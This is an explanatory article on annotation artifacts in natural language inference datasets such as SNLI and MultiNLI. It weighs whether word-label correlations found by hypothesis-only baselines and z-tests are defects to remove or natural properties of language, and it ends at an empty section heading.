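# Annotation artifacts in language data: defects to remove or natural properties of language, and how each view would evaluate models

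## Natural language inference data and the patterns annotators leave in it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because the right label can depend on almost anything in a sentence, including tense and quantifiers, as well as on background knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Training and testing models on this task requires many labelled pairs, and the largest collections come from paid workers who wrote sentences to fit instructions.

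Natural language inference datasets contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote or labelled the data and that help predict the label. On the best-known dataset, a simple classifier that is not given the premise picks the right label about two-thirds of the time. Researchers disagree about whether such patterns are defects in the data or ordinary properties of language, and each view leads to a different way of testing models.

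### One premise, three labels

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," since the dogs may be old and there may be no stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

Two dogs could run through a field while other pets sit on a couch, so the last pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, discuss a harder case, in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they describe different ones. To avoid this ambiguity, they had every pair describe a single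 photograph, which largely determined how they collected the data.

### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The hand-labelled sets from the main earlier series of challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network.

The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowd workers had written for some 30,000 photographs. Each worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform saw one caption but not the photograph. The instructions asked for one alternative caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false, and illustrated each request with the sentences about dogs above. Each label had its own text field, so the worker wrote a sentence to fit a given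 label, which makes SNLI elicited data. About 2,500 people took part, and their hypotheses tended to be as short as the task allowed, around seven words.

About a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the test set, then went through a checking stage in which four more workers labelled each pair. A pair received a final "gold" label if at least three of the five votes agreed. About 98% of the pairs passed, 58% of them unanimously. This stage catches wrong labels, but not a worker's habit of writing a negated sentence for every contradiction, because each of those pairs is correct on its own and the skew shows only across many examples.

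*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept the method but changed the premises. Its Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The 387 annotators again wrote one sentence per label, using five versions of the prompt suited to different genres. Only five genres have training examples. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

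Under this procedure, every premise appears with all three labels, so a premise alone carries no information about the answer. A hypothesis alone can carry such information, because an annotator wrote it with one label in mind.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

Three Stanford students, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman, found by accident that a classifier can often predict the label of an SNLI example from the hypothesis alone. In *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, they tested whether adding the original photographs would help a model on SNLI, and trained classifiers on various combinations of inputs. The premise alone gave 33% accuracy, which is chance for three labels. They expected the same from the hypothesis alone, but a linear classifier reached 62.1% and a small neural network 64.6%. Potts (2020), in teaching material for the course in which the project began, dates the finding to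 2016 and credits it to Leonid Keselman. Three research groups published it independently in 2018.

This method is now called the hypothesis-only baseline. A researcher removes the premises, trains a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, tests it on unseen hypotheses, and compares its accuracy with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. If labels depended on the premise, the two scores should be close. Tsuchiya (2018) illustrates this dependence in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", which follows from a premise about two boys swimming there and contradicts one about two women. The same test is called a partial-input baseline when applied to any task where part of the input can be withheld.

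In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences. The classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) removed the premise encoder from a neural network built for the full task and ran the rest on ten datasets. They found the largest relative gains on SNLI and MultiNLI. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence from single words.

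| Study | Classifier | Test data | Hypothesis only | Majority or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitzmann and colleagues | small neural network | SNLI | 64.6% | 33% |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |
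| Poliak and colleagues | neural sentence encoder | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |

The neural encoder beats Naive Bayes by less than six points, so most of the usable signal on SNLI must be in individual words. Tsuchiya also ran the test on SICK, an earlier, smaller dataset with similar vocabulary, whose sentences come from applying hand-written rules to existing captions. The classifier scored 56.7% there, the same as the majority baseline.

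The 67% accuracy is higher than the share of examples whose labels artifacts reveal, because a classifier with no information would still be right a third of the time. Suppose the hypothesis settles the label for a share *k* of the examples and the classifier picks at random on the rest. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/3 = 0.67, so *k* is about one half. The same calculation for the matched MultiNLI set gives a little under a third. This estimate is crude, since most cues shift the odds without settling the label, but it is a fairer measure of the effect's size than raw accuracy.

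Even so, the result changes how earlier scores should be read. The best classifier in the original SNLI paper, which saw both sentences, reached 78.2%, only eleven points more than fastText reached without the premise. The classifier's features included an indicator for every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, which is roughly the information fastText uses. Potts concludes that each SNLI model should be compared with a hypothesis-only version of itself rather than with chance.

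### Words and lengths that predict the label

To find out which words carry the signal, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word that is equally likely under every label, positive for a word that occurs with the label more often than independence predicts, and negative for one that occurs with it less often. PMI also equals the logarithm of the ratio *p*(class | word) / *p*(class). With three equally common labels, a word that occurs with contradiction 90% of the time has a PMI of log(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about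 0.99 in natural logarithms, and the maximum is log 3, about 1.10.

A word that occurs once reaches that ceiling automatically, so a raw ranking would be full of words that rank high by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the counts before computing the score. If a word occurs once, its counts for the three labels become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to almost nothing. The PMI of a word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, hardly changes. The ranking still places little weight on very common words that lean slightly toward one label, a gap that matters later to defenders of the strictest view.

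The top-ranked words for entailed hypotheses in SNLI are generic ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because a worker who reads "dog", "guitar" or "beach" can write something certainly true by being less specific. Workers also replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they have to add something plausible that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, and they tend to use modifiers ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives such as "favorite", and clauses of cause or purpose. The top words for contradictions include negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also include "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

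Poliak and colleagues produced a similar list with a simpler measure, dividing the number of times a word occurs with a label by its total occurrences. In their SNLI counts, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Three of their top ten contradiction words refer to sleep.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The strategies above would lead one to expect this difference, since adding detail lengthens a sentence and removing it shortens it. The effect is weaker in MultiNLI.

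Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The example answers shown to every SNLI worker include "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" for neutral. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the annotators. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by repeating the collection with a different example.

Negation became the standard illustration of an artifact, but it explains less of the effect on SNLI than the attention to it suggests. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, tagged 100 random test pairs by hand and found one in which the writer had contradicted the premise by inserting a negation. Williams and colleagues found negation in only 5% of SNLI's development pairs. The students' hypothesis-only classifiers also did best on entailment, not contradiction. Negation is far more common in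 MultiNLI, at 31% of pairs, but its link to contradiction is looser there, since only 48% of those pairs are contradictions. The baseline's accuracy comes from many small habits, and even the strongest cue words are individually rare. None of the top five for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's.

### Why a shared pattern raises the score

An in-distribution test set comes from the same procedure as the training set. This is the norm in machine learning, and SNLI follows it. The same pool of workers, under the same instructions, wrote the training pairs and the 10,000 test pairs. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption in only one part of the data so that a model could not benefit from memorised premises, but the workers' habits appear in every part.

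Suppose a word occurs in 3% of hypotheses and 90% of those are contradictions, in both training and test data. A model that has learned only this association gets 90% of these examples right instead of a third, which adds 0.03 × (0.90 − 0.33), or about 1.7 percentage points, to its overall accuracy. Several dozen such words, some of them overlapping, would account for a score like fastText's. If the word were spread evenly over the labels in the test set, the gain would be zero, and if it mostly accompanied entailment there, the model would lose points. On an in-distribution test, this model gets the same score as one that compares the two sentences if both get the same examples right. Gururangan and colleagues therefore also scored models separately on the examples their classifier had missed.

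More data of the same kind does not help. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows that when annotators favour certain pairings of word and label, a larger sample only lets us measure that bias more precisely. New subject matter does not help much either. MultiNLI's mismatched test set covers genres absent from the training data, yet fastText scores only 1.6 points lower on it than on the matched set. The people who wrote its hypotheses were still carrying out the same three requests.

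Accuracy can fall much further when a model is tested on a different dataset. Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it scored 46.7%, ten points below a model that always answers "neutral". It labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suspected that the two projects had presented the labelling task to their workers in subtly different ways, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to artifacts.

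### The question in dispute

Nobody in this debate doubts the scores, but people disagree over whether a regularity that predicts the label without the premise is a fault in the data or something a competent reader would also know and use. Negation is a hard case. Potts, in *Natural Language Inference*, calls it "our best way of establishing relevant contradictions", which gives its correlation with the contradiction label a basis in language. He also counts it as an artifact, because one could write a dataset in which negation went with the other labels and no human reader would be confused. For example, "The man is asleep" entails "The man is not dancing", so a negated hypothesis can carry the entailment label.

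In the strictest form of the defect view, put forward by Gardner and colleagues, no single word in a language understanding task should carry information about the label, and a test score means little until such correlations are gone. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that many of these regularities are natural properties of language, because readers rely on default readings of words and sentences when the context does not settle the meaning. Eisenstein (2022) develops a third, causal view with a small formal model in *Informativeness and Invariance*. On this view, we should judge each feature separately by whether changing it would change the correct label, which we can determine only from knowledge of the task.

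## The case that artifacts are defects to remove

The defect view has a modest form and a strong form. The modest form holds that if a task has two inputs, nobody should be able to work out the label from only one of them. The strong form is Gardner and colleagues' ban on single words that give information about the label. They note that NLI researchers already widely share the intuition behind this ban, which is that a word such as "cat" or "sleeping" should not reveal whether one sentence follows from another.

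### Inference should depend on both sentences

NLI concerns a relation between two sentences, so a system that picks a label without the premise cannot be judging that relation. Poliak and colleagues therefore treat dependence on both sentences as a necessary, or at least desirable, condition for interesting inference. They leave open what else a system would need to be credited with understanding language.

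An earlier competition run by the US standards agency, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), had a similar rule. It allowed background knowledge to help a text entail a hypothesis, but excluded hypotheses that the knowledge entails by itself. "Paris is the capital of France" would be no use as a hypothesis, because anyone who knows the fact will accept it whatever the text says.

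Annotation artifacts can let a model predict the label without the premise even when background knowledge doesn't help. Background knowledge does not settle whether "Nobody is singing" is true of an unseen photograph, but a classifier trained on SNLI can learn that an annotator probably wrote the sentence as a contradiction. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, found that the words "nobody is" favoured contradiction by odds of 222 to 1. To rule this out, they proposed that the label should be independent of the hypothesis when the premise is not given.

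$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{hypothesis}) = p(\text{label})$$

The left side is the probability of a label given only the hypothesis, and the right side is the label's overall frequency. Tan and colleagues call this equality conditional independence in one passage and marginal independence in another. Marginal independence is the accurate term, because the label must depend on the hypothesis once the premise is known.

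SNLI meets the matching condition for premises by design. To meet it for hypotheses, each hypothesis would also have to appear equally often with each label, but nobody paired SNLI's hypotheses with new premises. Most sentences could appear with all three labels. For example, "The man is asleep" follows from a premise about a man snoring in bed, contradicts one about a man juggling, and is neutral towards one about a man on a train.

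Poliak and colleagues make an exception for models that judge a hypothesis using knowledge of the world. They do not regard this as strictly wrong, but they want evaluators to know when it happens. One of their ten datasets uses templates to build hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a model can judge both correctly if it knows what experts and campaigns are. Their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on this dataset, against a majority baseline of 65.4% and a previous best of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. A second dataset makes hypotheses by automatically replacing a word of the premise, which sometimes produces nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". The model appears to have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses are not entailed, a pattern that comes from the word substitution and not from knowledge of the world. Of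 50 hypotheses that it correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly marked as not entailed.

Other researchers allow no such exception. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply the modest form to tests of visual understanding, where the image takes the place of the premise. They define a shortcut as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the image redundant. This includes both quirks of the data, such as a benchmark in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and real knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. The stricter rule makes sense for a test of vision, since a model can use knowledge about refrigerators without looking at the image. It fits NLI less well, because the task has always let readers apply background knowledge to the premise.

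A low score without the premise is reassuring only if the model could learn the dataset's regularities. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, as evidence that its examples require both sentences. These scores appear to come from prompting two general-purpose language models, not from training a classifier on the hypotheses. Brown and colleagues found that training can raise a low score. Without images, a language model scored about 25% on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. After training on the text of other questions from the same benchmark, it gained 5.4 points on one and 13.6 on the other.

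A high score from partial input also does not by itself prove that a dataset is flawed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines models that answer multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. Some of them infer the missing question and then solve it, which takes skill. This objection has little force against the SNLI results, where classifiers that add up evidence from single words get more than 60% right even though they cannot reconstruct the missing photograph caption.

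Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) took hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and tested them on a similar dataset written by GPT-4. A Naive Bayes classifier scored 82% on the GPT-4 data, compared with 64% on SNLI, and a neural network scored 88%, compared with 72%. GPT-4's data is therefore worse than SNLI by Tan and colleagues' requirement.

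### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues extend the requirement from whole hypotheses to single features, and from NLI to language understanding in general. They define a competency problem as a task in which the labels are equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, and features that are either present or absent, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

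where *y* is one of the labels and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the presence of feature *i*. With SNLI's three labels the value is one third. Any departure from it counts as a spurious correlation. In most of their analysis the features are words, though they admit that what counts as a "simple" feature is somewhat arbitrary. The name alludes to the linguist's notion of competence, here the ability of speakers to understand almost any well-formed sentence of their language.

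Gardner and colleagues' main example of a spurious clue is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most people would call it a legitimate clue, since reviews that contain it are usually positive. They argue that meaning comes from combining words, and that each word alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole. "Amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that one word. Its link with positive reviews reflects what reviewers tend to write. A model that learns the link has therefore learned something about reviewers, and we cannot tell from a high score whether it has also learned how English expresses opinions.

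The competency definition improves on earlier practice because researchers no longer have to decide case by case which correlations are spurious. They had been calling correlations spurious when they looked odd, such as the one between "cat" and the contradiction label, without saying what separated them from legitimate ones.

However, the argument from competent readers does not fully support the definition. A competent reader can take "amazing" as some evidence of a good review and still change their mind after reading the rest. A test needs many negative reviews that contain the word to catch a model that cannot do this. But the definition requires exactly half of the reviews containing the word to be negative, and that proportion does not follow from how competent readers read.

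Gardner and colleagues make an exception in another task, deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. The phrase belongs to the verb in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and to the noun in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs." They counted how often each pair of verb and preposition went with each answer, and found that "have" and "of" almost always goes with the noun, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English. They say this correlation is not an artifact, even though it violates the uniform condition. They excuse it because of what they know about English grammar, which is the kind of case-by-case judgement the definition was supposed to replace.

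Meeting the competency condition would not guarantee that a model needs the premise. Suppose that in a two-label dataset, two words each appear in half of the hypotheses, independently of each other, and the label is "entailment" whenever exactly one of them appears. Each word alone is equally common with both labels, but a classifier that checks for both words gets every example right without the premise. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who call the condition's definition of spurious correlation "every-word", object that combinations of words would also need balancing.

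### Biased writing as rejection sampling

To explain how correlations enter a dataset, Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an ideal, unbiased source and rejects some of them. In this source, a word such as "amazing" is equally common with positive and negative labels. If an example pairs the word with a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. The writer keeps all other examples.

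Let *f* be the share of examples in the ideal source that contain the word. The probability that the person ends up with an example that has both the word and a positive label is

$$p_b(y,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}f\,r\,p_b(y,x).$$

The first term covers a draw that already has both. The second covers a draw that has the word with a negative label, which the person rejects, and the process starts again with the same chances as before. Solving the equation gives *f*/(2 − *fr*). The probability of ending up with the word under either label follows in the same way:

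$$p_b(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}f(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}f\,r\,p_b(x) = \frac{f(2-r)}{2-fr}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the share of examples with the word that are positive:

$$p_b(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The frequency *f* cancels, so the same rejection rate *r* skews a rare word and a common one equally. Suppose 100 draws contain the word, 50 for each label. With *r* = 0.2, the person keeps 50 positive and 40 negative examples, so the positive share is 50/90, or about 0.56. With *r* = 0.5, they keep 50 positive and 25 negative, and the share rises to about 0.67. If they reject every negative example, all the remaining examples with the word are positive.

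Gardner and colleagues offer rejection sampling as a rough description of what results when writers find some combinations less natural than others, or when instructions prime them to use certain words. They do not suggest that people actually write sentences by rejection sampling.

The formula also shows why collecting more examples does not help, since the sample size *n* does not appear in it. The sample size affects only how far the observed share is likely to stray from 1/(2 − *r*). Each example with the word is either positive or not, so this is a Bernoulli variable, like the toss of a weighted coin. If *p* is the probability of a positive label, the variance of the observed share is

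$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2-r}\cdot\frac{1-r}{2-r} = \frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

The formula in the published paper squares the whole fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)², apparently by mistake. With no bias, it gives a variance of 1/(16*n*), but the proportion of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin has a variance of 1/(4*n*). This is harmless because both versions shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, and the statistical test later in the paper uses the correct variance.

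With *r* = 0.2 and 100 occurrences of the word, the standard error (the typical sampling fluctuation) is about 0.05. The expected share of 0.56 is then only about one standard error above one half, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the same share is eleven standard errors above one half. The two datasets are equally biased, but the bias is unmistakable in the larger one, which also gives a model far more examples from which to learn it.

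Hiring more annotators helps only if their biases differ. One person's fondness for a word can cancel out another's dislike of it, but shared instructions bias everyone in the same direction. Gardner and colleagues also analyse small edits to existing examples, which can in theory cancel the bias if about half of them change the label.

The derivation shows that biased selection produces correlations, but not that every correlation comes from biased selection, because it assumes an ideal source in which all words are uninformative. No one has observed such a source, and it would be an odd one for film reviews, since real reviewers use "amazing" mainly as praise. Under the model, their reviews would have to be a biased sample of some other, balanced body of text.

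### A statistical test for artifacts

The same assumptions give a test for any word in a dataset. The null hypothesis is that nobody rejected anything, so the word should be equally common with every label. Gardner and colleagues measure the departure from this with a *z*-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected under the null hypothesis, and *n* is the number of occurrences. The result is the difference between the two shares, measured in standard errors.

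Suppose a word in SNLI appears with the neutral label 40% of the time, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is one third. If the word occurs 900 times, the standard error is √(0.222/900), or 0.0157, and *z* is 0.0667/0.0157, or about 4.2. If it occurs 3,600 times, the standard error is half as large and *z* is about 8.5.

The *z* needed to call a word biased depends on how many words the researcher tests. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so at the usual 1% significance level about 280 would look biased by chance even if none were. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A word then counts as biased only if it is significant at the 0.01/28,000 level, or about one in 2.8 million, which requires a *z* of about 4.96. The word with 3,600 occurrences passes this threshold and the word with 900 does not, although both lean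 equally towards neutral.

Both words have the same pointwise mutual information (PMI), about 0.18, which would put them far down a ranking like that of Gururangan and colleagues. The *z*-test therefore picks up many more words than a PMI ranking does, including ones nobody would have suspected. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. The first two probably reflect the purpose clauses common in neutral hypotheses.

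A high *z* is evidence that a word is associated with a label, but it can mislead as a measure of how strongly the word predicts that label. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) calculated a *z* of 92.9 for "sleeping" and 68.4 for "nobody", both for contradiction. "Nobody" is the more reliable clue, but "sleeping" has a higher *z* because it is more common. They also tested features other than words. For the label chosen by a hypothesis-only neural network, *z* exceeded 420 for all three labels, far above any single word. For hypotheses that share more than 80% of their words with the premise, *z* was 123.3 for entailment. A hypothesis-only baseline could not reveal that shortcut, because measuring the overlap requires both sentences.

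Because *z* grows with the number of occurrences, the number of words that fail the test also depends on the size of the dataset. *CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a dataset for judging whether everyday statements are plausible, applies the test with the same significance level and correction. It flags 83 of 3,852 words and concludes that they are too rare to affect the quality of the evaluation much. A larger dataset collected the same way would probably have more flagged words. The count is useful for comparing datasets of similar size, but a low count in a small dataset is weak evidence that its writers were unbiased.

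### What models do with a single word

A correlation in the data matters less if models don't use it. Gardner and colleagues tested whether two pretrained language models do: ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset. They gave each model one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. They then averaged the model's probability for a label across the two inputs.

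They used every word that occurred at least 20 times and assigned it to the label for which its *z* was highest. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. If the model had learned nothing from the correlations, it should give the label about the same probability for both groups.

| Training data | Label | Extra probability for high-*z* words |
|---|---|---|
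| SNLI | entailment | +14.7 points |
| SNLI | neutral | +7.9 points |
| SNLI | contradiction | +12.5 points |
| RTE | entailment | +2.2 points |

The SNLI model had clearly learned the correlations, including some weak ones between common words and labels. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller on RTE because it has about a hundredth as much data. This fits their account of sample size, but the two models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

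They tested single words as the cleanest way to measure a model's prior leaning, because swapping words within real sentences would have made most of the sentences nonsensical. They caution that the results may not fully reflect how the model treats the same words in context. An empty premise also gives the model no better evidence to use, and a lean of 15 points might disappear once a real premise settles the question.

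Tan and colleagues tested models trained on SNLI by shuffling the premises, so that each hypothesis appeared with the wrong one, and scoring the answers against the original labels. A model that relied only on the relation between the two sentences should have scored about 33%. A model that encoded the sentences separately fell from 70% to 50%, and a stronger model that compared them word by word fell from 88% to 40.5%. Both models still relied partly on the hypothesis alone when given a premise, though the stronger one did so much less.

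### Testing competence and building a classifier

Gardner and colleagues say the correlation between a word like "amazing" and a positive label is useful if the aim is to sort film reviews accurately. If two-thirds of the reviews containing the word are positive, as in the case with *r* = 0.5, a classifier with no other information should answer "positive", and it will be right two-thirds of the time. On data that met the competency condition, the same rule would be right half the time. The correlation is a defect only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

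This means a correlation is "spurious" only relative to a purpose, which limits what the defect view asks for. The case for removing correlations is strongest for test data, because test scores are supposed to measure understanding. Gardner and colleagues are more tentative about training data, saying only that it should "presumably" meet the condition too.

The two aims conflict in film reviews, because future reviewers will keep using "amazing" as praise and a classifier that relies on this will keep benefiting. The conflict is much milder in NLI. Researchers built SNLI to train and test models of meaning, and hardly anyone needs a system that guesses which label a crowd worker had in mind when writing about a photograph. Learning that crowd workers often contradict a caption by saying its subject is asleep raises a model's score on SNLI, but it helps little in judging whether a contract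 or a news report supports a claim.

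## The case that such regularities belong to language

A reader who sees "amazing" in a film review has good reason to expect praise. Gardner and colleagues would balance the word across positive and negative reviews so that a test does not reward this expectation. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that the expectation sometimes misleads, but they think a competent reader needs it because most texts leave much unsaid. They want a model to learn both that "amazing" usually signals praise and what "not amazing" means.

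They do not deny that annotation artifacts exist. Schwartz worked with Gururangan on the 2018 paper that documented them in SNLI and MultiNLI. Their own paper is an opinion piece that argues mainly from small constructed examples, so its case depends on reasoning rather than new measurements.

### Three definitions of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things occur together without a causal relation between them. Schwartz and Stanovsky find that language researchers use the term in three senses, which they call "ingenuine", "ungeneralizable" and "every-word".

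An ingenuine correlation is one with no apparent reason behind it. In a 2022 seminar talk on the paper, Schwartz gave the examples of "cat" and "sleeping", which correlate with the contradiction label in SNLI. This sense of the term matches most people's intuitions, but people disagree about what counts as a reason. The word "not" also correlates with contradiction, and many would call that correlation genuine. A genuine correlation can still mislead a model, as when "amazing" appears in a sarcastic review.

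An ungeneralizable correlation works for some examples but fails in new contexts, whatever its origin. Researchers who use this sense usually mean strong correlations, such as words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI), so they still have to decide how strong a correlation must be to matter.

Gardner and colleagues count any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, a definition Schwartz and Stanovsky call "every-word". "Cat" is spurious in all three senses, assuming its link with contradiction disappears outside SNLI. "Amazing" is clearly spurious only in the every-word sense.

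### Balancing combinations of words

Gardner and colleagues distrust single words because context can reverse their meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that context can reverse the meaning of a phrase too, and illustrate this with a toy dataset for judging opinions:

| Use | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
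| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each word in the training set occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model could label all four phrases correctly by learning what the words mean or by memorising the phrases. A model that memorised them would label "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good". It would have to guess the label for "good", which contains no pair of words it has seen. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing every spurious correlation would require balancing pairs of words as well, and then longer expressions such as "worst day ever".

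They then show what happens if the balancing goes all the way. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary digits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its four cases are already balanced for single digits, since a 0 or a 1 in either position goes equally often with each output. Balancing the pairs requires adding each pair again with the opposite output:

| Input | Correct output | Output in the added example |
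|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now occurs equally often with both outputs, so there is nothing left to learn. Likewise, if the longest text in any collection has *n* words, balancing all combinations of up to *n* words also balances the complete texts, so even a perfect reader could not predict the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal.

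The XOR example is less damaging than it looks, because all four added examples have the wrong label. One can often offset a phrase with a longer, correctly labeled text instead. Suppose we add "not very good" (negative), "not very bad" (positive), "good" (positive) and "bad" (negative) to the toy training set. Every word is still balanced, and "very good" and "very bad" now occur once with each label. Only "not good" and "not bad" still predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky exclude this remedy by assuming that balancing is the last step and that nobody can add longer texts afterwards. That assumption fits methods that filter examples, but not methods that write new ones.

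In NLI, balancing also has a natural stopping point. If the first digit in the original XOR table stands for the premise and the second for the hypothesis, the table meets the modest defect view's standard, because neither input alone predicts the label but the two together determine it. One could balance every word and phrase in the hypotheses, and even whole hypotheses, without affecting the relation between the two sentences. The argument from combinations is therefore an objection to removing every correlation from a dataset, but not to requiring that the label not be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

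### Fallback meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that the right amount of balancing, if it exists, would be undesirable. They start from a maxim of the philosopher Paul Grice: "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to supply, and Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit. Readers fill the gaps with fallback meanings, the default interpretations of words and sentences.

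Their main example is the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" When they wrote the paper in 2022, the sensible answer without further context was Joe Biden. In the context of 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and in the first season of the television series *The West Wing*, it is the fictional Josiah Bartlet. Conversation would be difficult if people refused to answer such questions until someone specified the year and whether the question was about the real world or a fictional one.

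Common sense also relies on generalizations that have exceptions. People are happy when they receive a gift, unless the gift is unwelcome, and an elephant is taller than a zebra, unless the elephant is tiny. To balance the first generalization, a dataset would need as many disappointed recipients as happy ones. A model that learned only from this dataset would have no reason to expect a recipient to be happy unless the text said so. Schwartz and Stanovsky think an interpreter, human or machine, has to infer the most probable context of a statement and needs such expectations to do it.

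They consider the objection that balancing might remove only the general link between Biden and the presidency, leaving the link specific to 2022. They reply that texts often omit the date. They also admit that defaults can be wrong. For example, many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, perhaps because a country's largest city is often its capital. They still want models to use defaults in many cases, but sometimes prefer a model that asks for more information or declines to answer.

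This argument makes a good case for world knowledge, but it does not show that a model must get that knowledge from a particular task's training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky say that large models arguably learn much of what they need from pretraining text. A balanced NLI dataset might teach such a model not to use its knowledge of elephants when doing NLI, but it would not erase that knowledge. Losing the use of it in one task is a smaller loss, and they do not measure it.

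### What balancing can still do

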